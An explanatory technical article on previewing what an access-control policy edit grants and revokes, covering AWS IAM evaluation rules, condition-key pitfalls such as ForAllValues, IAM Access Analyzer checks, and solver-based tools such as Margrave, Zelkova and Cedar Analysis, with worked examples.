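# Effective-permission analysis: previewing what an access-control change grants and revokes

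## How access rules are decided and why their text hides the effect

Effective-permission analysis checks an edit to an access-control policy before the edit takes effect. A policy is a set of written rules that decides who may do what to which resource, such as which staff can read a payroll file or whether a stranger on the internet can download a folder. The analysis compares the current rules with the edited ones and reports what access people and programs would gain or lose.

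Effective-permission analysis is needed because of the way organizations write access rules. A full table, with a row for every user and a column for every resource, would be easy to compare with a new version. But Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* that such a table becomes unwieldy as an organization grows. Modern policy languages replace it with short general rules, which are quicker to write but have consequences that are harder to see. Fisler and colleagues imagine a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator hurriedly changes the policy, and somebody reloads the page and finds the information gone, but nobody yet knows what else the change did.

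People usually review a policy change with a text diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of the policy file. The diff shows which lines changed, but the reader has to work out what the change does. This is easy for some edits, but for others the size and wording of the diff give almost no clue to the effect because of how the system evaluates requests against the policy.

### How a policy answers a request

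A request is one attempt at access. It has a principal (the person, program or role that makes it), an action, a resource, and a set of conditions (the circumstances of the attempt). *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (Dahan, 2022) reports on a talk by two engineers from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and reproduces a request in full. The request is from a role belonging to Bob, to create a storage folder (AWS calls it a bucket) named "my-bucket". It also lists Bob's account number, the network address, the time, the absence of a second login factor, and a tag that puts the role in the project "blue". AWS calls the names of these facts condition keys. Requests differ in which keys they include, and the differences matter.

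Each rule either allows or denies requests and lists the principals, actions and resources it covers, sometimes with conditions. An asterisk stands for any run of characters, so "cs240/\*" covers every file in the folder cs240. In Dahan's example, one rule allows the creation of any bucket if the caller's project tag is "blue". Bob's request fits every part of this rule, so the rule matches.

Three principles turn the matching rules into an answer:

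1. The answer starts as no.
2. A matching allow rule turns it into yes.
3. A matching deny rule turns it back into no, however many allow rules match.

Put as a formula, a policy allows a request *q* exactly when

*(some allow rule matches q) and not (some deny rule matches q)*.

The software that enforces the rules at AWS looks for a deny rule first and stops as soon as it finds one, according to AWS (2025), but the outcome is the same. (The owner's master login, the "root user", is an exception to the starting no.)

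A request can therefore fail for two reasons, as AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains. An implicit deny means no rule matched, and an explicit deny means a deny rule matched. Anyone planning an edit needs to know which kind applies, because a new allow rule overrides an implicit deny but not an explicit one.

Other policy languages settle conflicts differently. XACML, the standard language that Fisler and colleagues studied, lets the policy writer choose whether a deny prevails, a permit prevails, or the first applicable rule decides. The same text can therefore give different answers under different conventions, so an analysis has to follow the convention of the system that will enforce the rules.

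### Effective permission and the access difference

More than one policy usually applies to a request. Within a single AWS account, one policy may be attached to the caller and another to the resource. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as a union, in which an allow in either policy is enough unless either one explicitly denies the request. Other kinds of policy can narrow the result further. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues built an analysis tool for the whole AWS system because formal accounts of single policies did not capture how the types interact. A principal's effective permission is the access it has once all the applicable rules are combined, so it may not be written in any single file.

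The access difference follows from this. Let *Old* be the set of all requests that the rules allow before an edit, and *New* the set that they allow afterwards. Then

*granted* = requests in *New* but not in *Old*,

*revoked* = requests in *Old* but not in *New*.

Fisler and colleagues ask for a change's grants when they look for every request that was denied before and is now permitted. Grants and revocations have to stay separate because one edit can cause both. If somebody replaces "students" with "assistants" in an allow rule, students may lose access to a file that assistants gain, and the total number of permissions would stay the same.

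An example shows how far the difference can depart from what the author had in mind. In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, set out the meaning of the AWS policy language in logic, and they illustrated it with the files of a university course. In a simplified notation, one policy reads:

```
allow  students    read  cs240/Exam.pdf
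allow  assistants  read  cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf
```

Another policy for the same folder reads:

```
allow  anyone      read  cs240/*
deny   students    read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

Suppose an administrator replaces the first with the second. The edit revokes nothing, since students could not read the answers before either. It lets students and assistants open every other file in the folder, such as a class roster, and lets everyone else in the world read the whole folder, including the answers. Yet the new text looks stricter on a quick reading, because it contains an explicit prohibition and the old text had none.

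### Why a text diff misleads

**Deleting one deny line.** Suppose the university keeps the course folder open to all callers on its own private network and closed to everyone else. It could write that as a broad allow and a broad deny, and an edit might then remove the second:

```
  allow  anyone  read  cs240/*
- deny   anyone  read  cs240/*  if the network is not the university's
```

Deleting one deny line can make an entire folder public, because an existing allow line that nobody changed now applies. In a long file, that allow line may be hundreds of lines away from the deletion. In a system with several policies, it may be in another file that the diff doesn't show.

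Deleting a deny rule produces the same diff whatever other rules exist, but how much access it opens depends on those rules. In AWS's explanation of the two kinds of deny, an example policy allows actions on the permission system itself whose names begin with "Get" or "List", and denies any whose names end in "Report". If somebody deletes the deny, the principal can fetch the report on access across the organization, because that action's name begins with "Get". The principal still cannot generate the report on login credentials, because that action's name begins with "Generate" and no allow rule covers it. If a second policy allows that action, the same deletion opens it too. If no allow rule covered any of the report actions, the deletion would change nothing.

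**Rewriting a policy from top to bottom.** The opposite happens too. Take the first course policy, the one with two allow lines, and reorganize it by file instead of by group:

```
- allow  students              read  cs240/Exam.pdf
- allow  assistants            read  cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf
+ allow  assistants            read  cs240/Answer.pdf
+ allow  students, assistants  read  cs240/Exam.pdf
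```

The two versions have no lines in common, but every request gets the same answer under both. Both let students read the exam and let assistants read both files. The order of the lines doesn't matter either. Backes and colleagues note that the language doesn't restrict the order of rules within a policy, and AWS's *Evaluation logic*, part of the manual for its notification service, adds that the order in which the system evaluates whole policies is also unimportant. Sorting a file of two hundred rules alphabetically therefore produces a large diff but doesn't change anyone's access.

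This holds only where the policy language ignores order. In an XACML policy where the first applicable rule decides, swapping an allow rule and a deny rule can reverse the answer for every request that matches both. A reviewer used to approving such reorderings on AWS without close review would be wrong to do the same there.

Rewriting rules without changing who has access still makes review harder. A reviewer who must read two hundred changed lines to confirm that access stays the same has less attention for a line that does change it, and such a line is easy to miss among the others.

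**Changing one word in a condition.** The hardest of these edits to catch by eye comes from Backes and colleagues. It concerns a message queue, a service that holds messages until some program collects them. The policy lets anyone send messages to the queue, on condition that they come from one particular source, "mytopic". The edit changes only the operator that makes the comparison:

```
- allow  anyone  send message  if ArnEquals               aws:SourceArn = mytopic
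+ allow  anyone  send message  if ForAllValues:ArnEquals  aws:SourceArn = mytopic
```

An ARN is the unique name that AWS gives to each resource, and the condition key aws:SourceArn holds the ARN of the source. The new line gives everyone access to the queue, even though its wording, that all values must equal "mytopic", looks at least as strict as the old line.

The two rules differ when a request lacks the key. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that an ordinary comparison such as ArnEquals is false when the key is missing. The old rule therefore requires that the key exist and that its value be "mytopic". ForAllValues requires the value to be "mytopic" only if the key exists, so the condition holds when the key is absent. Dahan gives the mathematical reason, which is that a statement about all members of a set is true when the set is empty.

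Requests here normally lack the key. According to AWS's list of condition keys, aws:SourceArn is present only when an AWS service calls the resource directly on behalf of another resource. Requests that a person or program sends straight to the queue never include it.

| Request | aws:SourceArn | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from "mytopic" | mytopic | allowed | allowed |
| Message from another AWS source | some other name | denied | denied |
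| Message sent directly by anyone | absent | denied | allowed |

The obvious way to test the edit is to send one message from the right source and one from a wrong source. Those tests cover the first two rows, and both would give the expected result. Only the third row differs, and an engineer would have to think of leaving the key out to test it.

ForAllValues is appropriate for keys that can hold several values at once, such as the list of labels a user wants to remove from a server, where it can require every value to be on an approved list. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* advises against using it with keys that hold a single value, such as aws:SourceArn, and recommends that allow rules using it include a separate test that the key is present.

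Dahan shows the same mistake in a bucket policy that seems to let only one role upload files but in fact lets anonymous callers do so, because an anonymous request lacks the key that names the caller's role. The security site unicrons.cloud (2024) tested a bucket with a ForAllValues condition and found that the condition was true for its own requests, which used no role and so lacked the key.

AWS's policy checker now issues a security warning when ForAllValues is used with a single-valued key, and AWS recommends deleting the prefix. This warning would catch the queue edit, but it checks only the wording and covers one known bad combination. It does not apply when an author uses ForAllValues on a multivalued key, where the operator belongs, but forgets to test that the key is present, which leaves the same gap open. Backes and colleagues argue that checks that search for suspicious patterns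 can miss real access because they do not fully account for what the rules mean together. Such checks would have little to detect after the deny line is deleted, because the remaining text is an ordinary allow rule.

### What a preview should report

A preview has to work from the sets of allowed requests, which are far too large to list. Backes and colleagues remark that people who try to enumerate every possible request soon find it intractable. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers are programs that make this enumeration unnecessary. An SMT solver takes a logical formula with unknowns, such as names, numbers and network addresses, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. If the formula is "the new rules allow this request and the old rules do not", any values the solver finds describe a witness, which is a concrete request that the edit newly allows.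 If it proves that no such values exist, the edit grants nothing. Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues describe, applies such solvers to policies, and it correctly classes the queue as closed to the world with the old operator and open with the new one.

A reader of the resulting report should not need to know any of this. The report should state in ordinary words what the edit grants and what it revokes, with an explicit "nothing" where a part is empty, since silence could also mean that nobody looked. A witness lets the reader test the general statement against a single case. The report should also name the rules that went into the comparison, because a deny in some policy that the analysis left out could still block the access, and an allow left out could mean that callers had it all along. For the queue edit, four lines are enough. The following report is illustrative and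 does not come from any real tool:

```
GRANTED   Anyone can send messages to the queue if the request has no aws:SourceArn.
REVOKED   Nothing.
EXAMPLE   An anonymous caller sends a message directly. Before: denied. After: allowed.
COMPARED  The queue's own policy, old and new. No other policies included.
```

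## Choosing the question and collecting the rules that answer it

The sample report on the queue covers only one policy, and rules in other files could change its answer. So an analyst has to choose the question and collect the rules that affect its answer before comparing anything.

The tools in IAM Access Analyzer, part of AWS's identity and access management (IAM) service, show these choices clearly because each answers one narrow question.

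### Four questions about access

| Question | Tool | What the user supplies | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything newly allowed? | CheckNoNewAccess | Two policies and their type | An edit that should not widen access |
| Is a named dangerous action allowed? | CheckAccessNotGranted | One policy, its type, and a list of actions, resources or both | A few actions that nobody should gain unnoticed |
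| Is the resource public? | CheckNoPublicAccess | One resource's policy and the type of resource | Data that strangers must never reach |
| Who can reach this resource? | Internal access findings | The resources and accounts to watch | A sensitive resource that many policies affect |

CheckNoNewAccess returns PASS if the second policy allows nothing beyond the first, and FAIL if it might, according to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*. In the notation used earlier, it tests whether *granted* is empty. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* tries it on a policy that lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new version drops that condition, and the check fails. A failed check returns the number of a rule responsible for the failure, but doesn't list who gained what. The check also ignores revocations, so an edit that locks everybody out passes.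 To detect lost access, an analyst can swap the two policies and run the check again.

CheckAccessNotGranted suits an organization that can specify in advance what access it wants to prevent. AWS's example is a pair of actions that stop or delete an account's audit log. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, if a user lists only actions, the check looks for those actions on any resource, and if a user lists only resources, it looks for any action on them. With both lists, it looks for any of the actions on any of the resources, and one match is enough to fail. The check doesn't compare the policy with an older version, so if the policy has allowed somebody to delete the audit log for years, an unrelated edit to it will fail too, and the result won't show that the problem is old.

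When AWS released *CheckNoPublicAccess* in June 2024, it covered 18 resource types. It now covers 26 and returns an error for any other type.

AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes limits that the three checks share. In rare cases the analysis can't determine whether a rule grants the access, and the check then fails, so a FAIL is a reason to read the rule, though a PASS is strong evidence. If several rules cause a failure, the tool reports only one, and the user has to fix it and rerun the check to find the next. Most important for a preview, the checks analyze only the policies the user supplies. They can't determine whether an account belongs to the organization, so they can't compare rules that depend on membership.

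### What to compare the edit with

CheckNoNewAccess accepts any policy as its baseline. If the baseline is the previous version of the policy, the check measures what access the edit adds. The baseline can also be a fixed reference policy that defines what no policy may ever allow.

Most of the sample reference policies that AWS publishes allow everything, then deny the access that should raise an alarm. One sample denies only the action that rewrites a sensitive bucket's access rules. If *D* is the set of requests that the reference policy denies, a new policy stays within the reference exactly when *New* contains no request from *D*.

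The two baselines can disagree about the same edit. Suppose the reference policy denies only the right to rewrite the rules of a payroll bucket:

| Edit | Against the previous version | Against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds permission to read a price list | FAIL | PASS |
| Adds the right to rewrite the payroll bucket's rules | FAIL | FAIL |
| Reorders a policy that already contains that right | PASS | FAIL |

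Somebody approving an edit needs to compare the new policy with the previous version, because only that comparison isolates what the edit does. However, every legitimate new permission fails this check, so reviewers see many failures that need no action. Small approved grants can also add up to broad access without any single comparison showing the total. Checking against a reference policy catches forbidden access however gradually it came about, but misses any danger the policy's author didn't foresee. Running both checks costs little beyond AWS's charge for each one.

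Reference policies are also easy to get slightly wrong. AWS warns against one that denies all storage actions on a single bucket. Some storage actions, such as listing every bucket in the account, cannot be restricted to a single bucket. The check ignores this, so it fails harmless policies.

### What counts as public

Whether a resource is public depends on how much access someone decides to count as public. A policy that admits everyone is public and one that admits a single named account is not, but most of the difficult cases are policies that admit a range of network addresses.

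*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS defined "public" for Block Public Access, a setting that can stop customers from attaching public policies to their resources. The definition had to match what customers mean by the word, be precise enough for a proof, and require no extra information from the customer. AWS chose to disregard the access that a policy gives to trusted entities, such as particular accounts, and to call the policy public if any access remains.

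IP addresses do not fit this scheme well. One company may own all the addresses that begin with 19, a block of 16,777,216 (2²⁴), and a policy that admits only that company should not count as public. But if every block in a policy counted as trusted, an author could admit the whole internet by listing hundreds of blocks, and the policy would still not count as public. After talking to customers, AWS decided to treat a policy as public if it admits more than 2²⁴ addresses.

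D’Antoni and colleagues work through a policy much like this one:

```
allow  account 444455556666   from addresses starting 200 or 201
allow  users named Alice      from addresses starting 14 or 15
allow  users named Bob        from addresses starting 20 or 21
deny   anyone                 from addresses starting 14
```

The first line is excluded because AWS assigns account numbers, which makes the account a trusted entity. User names are not trusted in this way because AWS does not assign them. Alice keeps one block after the deny and Bob has two, for a total of 50,331,648 addresses, three times the limit. The policy is therefore public, although a reader would probably say that it admits one account and two people.

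The analysis is fast enough for everyday use. On 700,000 real policies containing addresses, the more reliable of the paper's two methods finished within three seconds on all but seven. The threshold is a judgment. An edit that widens access from a hundred addresses to sixteen million does not make a resource public under this definition, so an analyst who asked only about public access would miss it, but CheckNoNewAccess would fail it.

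### Which rules to collect

A true answer about an AWS request can depend on six layers of rules:

| Layer | What it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policies | A user or role, including the policies of a user's groups | Grant access |
| Resource policy | One resource, such as a bucket | Grants access, sometimes to outsiders |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Caps what that user or role can do |
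| Service control policies | The principals of an organization's accounts | Cap what those principals can do |
| Resource control policies | The resources of an organization's accounts | Cap what anyone can do to them |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps what that session can do |

A deny in any layer is final. For a role that requests a resource in its own account, where the resource policy names the role, the rest combine like this:

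*effective = (identity ∪ resource) ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organization limits*

Here ∪ means that either side can allow the request, and ∩ means that both sides must allow it. The formula omits any cap that nobody has set.

AWS lists several exceptions to the formula. If the resource policy names a user or a particular session instead of a role, the permissions boundary and the session policy do not limit that grant unless they contain an explicit deny. An identity policy alone is never enough to grant access to an encryption key or permission to assume a role.

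Access also depends on information outside policy files. When an administrator adds a person to a group, the person gains whatever the group's policies allow, even though no policy text changes. The Block Public Access setting overrides the policy of any bucket it covers.

**A grant that an organization-wide rule blocks.** An administrator adds one line to the policy of a role that analysts use:

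```
Analyst role's policy     + allow  delete  audit-logs/*

Service control policy      allow  everything
                            deny   delete  audit-logs/*
```

CheckNoNewAccess correctly fails when it compares the two versions of the role's policy. But the organization's service control policy denies log deletion to every principal in the account, so analysts could not delete the audit logs before the edit and still cannot. An accurate report would therefore state that the edit grants nothing at present because the service control policy blocks the new line. The approver needs that reason as well as the result, since the line will take effect if anyone relaxes the service control policy.

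Organization-wide rules also differ in whom they restrict. Service control policies limit what an account's own principals can do, so they would not stop an outsider whom a bucket policy lets in. Stopping the outsider requires a resource control policy.

**A grant that comes from another file.** Maya belongs to a group whose members can read payroll files. Her own policy denies her that access, and an edit removes the denial:

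```
Maya's own policy           allow  read  calendar/*
                          - deny   read  payroll/*

Her group's policy          allow  read  payroll/*
```

Taken alone, the old and new versions of Maya's policy both allow her to read the calendar and nothing else, so CheckNoNewAccess passes. With the group's policy included, the edit lets Maya read the payroll. The PASS is correct because the payroll access does not come from the policy under test, but a reviewer would be wrong to take it to mean that nobody gains access.

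Comparing only one policy can also mislead about revocations. If an administrator deletes an allow line from Maya's policy but a bucket policy in the same account grants her the same access, comparing the old and new versions of her policy shows a loss of access, even though she keeps it.

Collection therefore has to start from the edited file. For an identity policy, the analyst finds every user and role that holds it, then their other policies, groups and limits, and then the policies of the resources that the edit mentions. The analyst may be unable to see some of the rules, as when a bucket policy grants access to another company's account. Access Analyzer has no information about the users or limits inside such an account, and AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that it reports the access even if nobody there can currently use it. When the aim is to miss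 no grant, the cautious choice is to assume that unseen rules allow the request.

### Combining the layers correctly

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why policies can't be analyzed separately and the answers then combined. In its example, a role named Ace in account 111 tries to read a bucket named Photo in account 222, which requires permission from both accounts.

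If Ace's own policy allows the read but the bucket has no policy, AWS refuses the request. If the bucket also has a policy that allows account 111, AWS allows the request even though that policy doesn't mention Ace, because the bucket's owner has granted access to the account, which has delegated it to Ace.

Suppose an analyst asks each policy separately whether it allows Ace. The answers are identical in the two cases: yes from Ace's policy and no from the bucket's side. Since AWS refuses one request and allows the other, no rule for combining those two answers can be right. Barnett and colleagues solve this by putting two questions to the bucket's policy, one about Ace and one about the account. Leaving denies aside, the request succeeds when

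*Ace's policy allows Ace, and (the bucket's policy allows Ace or the bucket's policy allows account 111)*.

Their tool builds formulas of this kind for any mixture of policy types and passes them to the same solvers that handle single policies. To check the tool, they generated about 1,500 test cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes (allow, implicit deny, explicit deny). They ran each case through their model, the software AWS uses to make real access decisions, and a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. The model and the AWS software gave the same result every time. The documentation did not adequately cover two edge cases, and AWS has since changed it.

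That is good evidence that the model combines policies correctly. The authors relied on the older single-policy tool to interpret the wording inside each policy and deliberately did not vary that wording in the tests, so the tests would not have caught mistakes in reading a condition such as ForAllValues. The authors also work for AWS, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the decision software is closed.

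The analysis is fast enough to be practical. Across a million requests from Amazon's own services, the median answer took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took 349 milliseconds or less.

One of those services does nearly what a preview should do. Before Amazon changes its own service control policies, a tool submits the proposed versions with the identity policies of the principals they cover. It checks that the change permits no access that should stay forbidden and that applications keep the permissions they need.

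### Who can reach a resource

AWS (2025) introduced internal access findings, an analysis across policy types, in June 2025. The customer picks the resources to watch, and Access Analyzer reports every user and role in the organization or account that can reach them. Each finding lists the actions one principal is allowed to take on one resource, along with their conditions. The analysis covers every layer in the table above except session policies, which last only as long as a session. Its findings can therefore overstate what a role can do in a session whose policy restricts it further.

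This answers the question security teams most often have about a sensitive database or bucket, but it doesn't preview changes. Access Analyzer examines the rules already in force once a day, so a dangerous edit can be live for hours before a finding appears. An analyst can use the findings to establish who has access before a change, but must use another method to determine who would have access after it. The service covers only six types of resource, including storage buckets and database tables, and it produces no internal findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles.

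Changes in 2026 have been smaller. Since January, AWS (2026) has named the responsible policy in many of its error messages for refused requests, instead of giving only the policy's type. When a preview predicts access but a test request is refused, these messages help the analyst find the deny missing from the collected rules. They don't help find a missing allow, because a request that succeeds produces no error.

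In early December 2026, AWS also previewed a service that gives each AI agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* found no explanation of how these identities will relate to existing roles and policies. Until AWS publishes an explanation, an analyst cannot tell whether they add another layer to the formula.

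## Comparing two policies exactly with logic

Once an analyst has collected the rules that apply before and after an edit, comparing them is a problem in logic. Let *old(q)* be a formula that is true exactly when the old rules allow request *q*, and let *new(q)* be the same for the new rules. If several layers of policy apply, each formula includes all of them. The effect of the edit then depends on whether two formulas can ever be true:

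*granted:* *new(q)* and not *old(q)*

*revoked:* *old(q)* and not *new(q)*

An SMT solver checks each formula and either returns a witness, which is a request that satisfies the formula, or proves that this side of the access difference is empty. The proof covers every request that the formulas can describe, whereas passing a set of tests shows only that the edit is harmless for the requests tested.

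### Four verdicts

The answers to the two questions combine into four verdicts:

| Can "new and not old" be true? | Can "old and not new" be true? | Verdict on the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

"Equivalent" is the most useful of these to a reviewer, because it means nobody has to read the changed lines for their effect on access, even after a large reordering.

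The other verdicts give the direction of a change but not its size. An edit is "more permissive" whether it lets one clerk read a price list or opens the payroll to the internet. A "less permissive" edit may remove access that people need for their work. "Incomparable" means that each policy allows something the other does not, as when an administrator replaces "students" with "assistants" in an allow rule. Many ordinary edits are incomparable, and an approver learns very little from that word alone.

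### Margrave's decision diagrams

Fisler and colleagues built Margrave, a tool of this kind for policies written in XACML, in 2005. It turns each policy into a decision diagram instead of using an SMT solver. The diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the request, with one question for each name the policy mentions, such as "Is the caller a student?" or "Is the action 'assign'?"

For example, a policy might let faculty assign grades and students receive them. Its diagram tests the caller first, then the action and the resource, and each path ends in a result. If the caller is neither faculty nor a student, the path leads directly to "not applicable", the XACML result for a request that no rule covers. The tests come in the same order on every path. The diagram stores identical parts only once and omits any test whose outcome makes no difference. Two policies that always give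 the same results therefore have the same diagram, however differently they are written.

To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams at once, giving each the same answers, until both reach a result. It then labels the endpoint with the pair of results. A diagram has four possible results: permit, deny, not applicable, and excluded. "Excluded" marks combinations that the user has declared impossible, such as a faculty member who is also a student. Four results before the edit and four after it make sixteen kinds of change:

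| Before and after | Kinds | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Same result both times (permit, deny or not applicable) | 3 | None |
| Deny or not applicable, then permit | 2 | Granted |
| Permit, then deny or not applicable | 2 | Revoked |
| Deny, then not applicable, or the reverse | 2 | None yet |
| Any pair that includes "excluded" | 7 | The case is impossible before, after or both |

The two kinds marked "none yet" are easy to overlook because the formulas for granted and revoked access ignore the difference between "deny" and "not applicable". A request that moves from "deny" to "not applicable" still fails, but if denies override allows, an allow rule added later could now let it through.

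Fisler and colleagues tried Margrave on a university's rules for grades. Faculty could assign and view both internal grades and external ones, which are final, and students could receive external grades. An edit then added teaching assistants and carelessly gave them the same rights as faculty. Margrave reported eight changes, all from "not applicable" to "permit". One of them looks like this in the raw output:

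```
00101001 N->P
```

Each digit is the answer to one question. The 1s stand for external grades, the action "assign" and the role of teaching assistant. The eight lines cover every combination of two kinds of grade, two actions (assign and view), and whether the assistant is also a student. Four of them involve external grades.

Nobody had given Margrave a requirement that assistants not access external grades. Fisler and colleagues argue that a vigilant user would notice the problem anyway, because adding assistants should not have affected those grades. After they corrected the rule, the list contained only assistants and internal grades.

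A later edit in the same example let relatives of faculty take courses and receive grades. All the differences concerned receiving grades, as intended, but some involved callers who were faculty themselves. That points to a case the author had missed, in which a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive final grades.

These examples are small enough to check by hand, but Fisler and colleagues also analyzed the access rules of Continue, a program that conferences used to manage paper submissions and reviews. Its policy needed 50 yes-or-no variables, so a full table would have had more than a quadrillion rows. Converting the policy to a diagram took about two seconds on a 1.5 GHz computer. Comparing two versions took 2 milliseconds, and the combined diagram had only 1,133 nodes. Alloy, a general-purpose modeling tool they had tried earlier, ran out of memory on less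 than a third of the same policy.

That result covers one application, and in the worst case a decision diagram grows exponentially with the number of questions. Margrave handled only part of XACML and left out complex conditions. Its developers expected that representing richer data directly, instead of as a fixed set of names, would make the diagrams grow enormously.

Later versions of Margrave let users write the comparison as a formula. In the tool's manual, *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, Nelson, Barratt and colleagues join the formulas for granted and revoked access with "or" and call the result a change-impact query. Margrave's COMPARE command builds this query automatically. Nelson and colleagues warn against casually printing every answer, because some queries have an enormous number of answers.

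### How Zelkova turns AWS policies into formulas

In an AWS policy, one asterisk can cover an unlimited number of file names, and one line can admit millions of network addresses, so there is no fixed list of questions to check. AWS's Zelkova tool therefore builds formulas whose unknowns are text, numbers and addresses, and passes them to SMT solvers.

As Backes and colleagues describe the translation, each rule becomes a formula of this shape:

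*(the principal is one of those listed) and (the action is one of those listed) and (the resource is one of those listed) and (every condition holds)*

Zelkova then combines the formulas for the allow and deny rules in the usual way. For each condition key, it adds an unknown for whether the request includes the key. The solver therefore also checks requests without the key, which is how Zelkova catches the ForAllValues edit.

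Names and addresses translate like this:

| In the policy | In the formula |
|---|---|
| cs240/Exam.pdf | the name equals "cs240/Exam.pdf" |
| cs240/\* | the name starts with "cs240/" |
| cs2\*/\*Exam | the name starts with "cs2", contains "/" and ends with "Exam" |
| 11.22.33.0/24 | the first 24 bits of the address are those of 11.22.33 |

An IPv4 address has 32 bits. Zelkova sets the bits that a range ignores to zero and compares the rest. Suppose an edit widens 11.22.33.0/24 to 11.22.0.0/16, so that only the first 16 bits have to match. The solver can prove that every address in the old range is also in the new one, so the edit revokes nothing. The address 11.22.40.1 shows that the edit grants new access, because it is in the new range but not the old one.

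Asterisks are easy to translate wrongly. The name "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it does not match the pattern "ab\*bc", which needs two b's, so Zelkova has to exclude "abc" explicitly. The pattern "a\*b\*c\*d" needs a "b" somewhere before a "c", so checking that a name contains both letters is not enough. Zelkova handles patterns with more than two asterisks as regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns.

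Such mistakes can hide a grant in a preview. If the formula for the old policy wrongly allows "abc", and an edit then grants access to "abc", the formula "new and not old" is false for that request, so the preview leaves it out.

**From the course policies to a witness.** The two policies for the course folder show the whole calculation. Reading is the only action, so the formulas need just a principal *p* and a file *f*. "Exam" and "Answer" stand for cs240/Exam.pdf and cs240/Answer.pdf:

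```
old:   (p = students and f = Exam)
       or (p = assistants and (f = Exam or f = Answer))

new:   f starts with "cs240/"
       and not (p = students and f = Answer)
```

The formula for revoked access is "old and not new". Every request that the old policy allows is for a file that starts with "cs240/", so the new policy could refuse one of these requests only if a student asked for the answers. The old policy never let students read the answers, so the formula cannot be true and the edit revokes nothing.

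The formula for granted access, "new and not old", is true when the new policy allows a request that the old policy denies. For a student, this rules out the exam, which the old policy allows, and the answers, which the new policy denies. Any other file in the folder satisfies the formula, so a student reading cs240/ClassRoster.pdf is a witness. Since this formula can be true and the other cannot, the verdict is "more permissive".

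A solver stops at the first witness it finds. Here it might return the student and the class roster. The change does grant that access, but it also lets a stranger read the answers, which is worse. To get another witness, the analyst adds a formula that excludes the first and runs the solver again. In 2018 Zelkova returned only the verdict, and Backes and colleagues listed the ability to show users a concrete request as future work.

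Wildcards make the comparison PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. But real policies are rarely hard cases. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions from actual use within 160 milliseconds.

Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer, because each solver fails on some problems. Backes and colleagues found that two widely used solvers could not determine whether any name matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". No name does, since anything that matches the first pattern also matches the second. They built the third solver for such cases.

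If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something that Zelkova can't translate, the result is "unknown". A preview has to report this, because an approver should react in opposite ways to "could not determine what this edit grants" and "this edit grants nothing". A program that treats a missing witness as an empty difference would print the second message when it should print the first.

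### An in-house checker at Stedi

A company can build such a checker without a cloud provider's resources. Stedi, a software company whose platform stores and processes customers' data, wrote one using the published description of Zelkova and Z3, a free solver from Microsoft. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) explain in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* that Stedi had to be able to prove that its employees could never reach that data.

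Their checker compares a role's policies with a set of permissions in question, such as reading and writing files. The role has all of those permissions if the formula "in question and not allowed to the role" can never be true, and none of them if "in question and allowed to the role" can never be true. If both formulas can be true, the role has only some of the permissions, and the checker classes the result as inconclusive.

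The inconclusive class led to the most improvements. In one test, Jeon and colleagues expected to find three roles that could read and write files, and no inconclusive roles. They found an inconclusive role that could read any file but write none. Checking only for the full set of permissions would have shown that this role lacked the full set, but not that it could read every file.

The checker was sometimes slow. On a thousand randomly generated policies, the median check took 58 milliseconds and nine in ten finished within 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took over twelve seconds. Some checks outside this test had taken a minute or more. Run times became more erratic as the number of wildcards grew. The checker also ignored conditions and resource policies, so it would have missed an edit that only loosened a condition, and any access that a bucket's own policy granted.

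### Cedar Analysis and what its proofs cover

AWS's policy language for its cloud grew with the needs of its users, and the analysis had to keep up. For Cedar, an open-source language for access rules inside applications, AWS worked the other way round and designed the language so that solvers could analyze it. In 2025 it released free tools for doing so, and AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates them on a photo-sharing application. In simplified notation, the original policy has one rule:

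```
allow  anyone  view, comment  if they own the photo,
                              or it is a PNG or JPEG and not private
```

A developer splits it into three rules that are easier to read:

```
allow  anyone  view, comment  if they own the photo
allow  anyone  view, comment  if it is a PNG or JPEG
deny   anyone  view, comment  if it is private
```

Each new rule corresponds to a phrase in the old one, and a reviewer could easily approve the change as a tidy-up. Cedar Analysis returns "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting. The formulas show why:

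*old* = owner or (image and not private)

*new* = (owner or image) and not private

The old rule applies "not private" only to strangers' access to images, but the new version applies it to everybody, since a deny overrides every allow. "Old and not new" simplifies to exactly *owner and private*, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. "New and not old" can never be true, so nobody gains access.

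| Request | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Owner views own public image | allowed | allowed |
| Owner views own private image | allowed | denied |
| Stranger views a public image | allowed | allowed |
| Stranger views a private image | denied | denied |

Dropping the deny rule and adding "unless it is private" to the rule about images fixes the mistake, and Cedar Analysis then returns "equivalent". Checking only for new access would have passed the faulty version, leaving the owners to discover the mistake. The verdict on that version did not include the owners' names, so the developer had to find out who had lost what.

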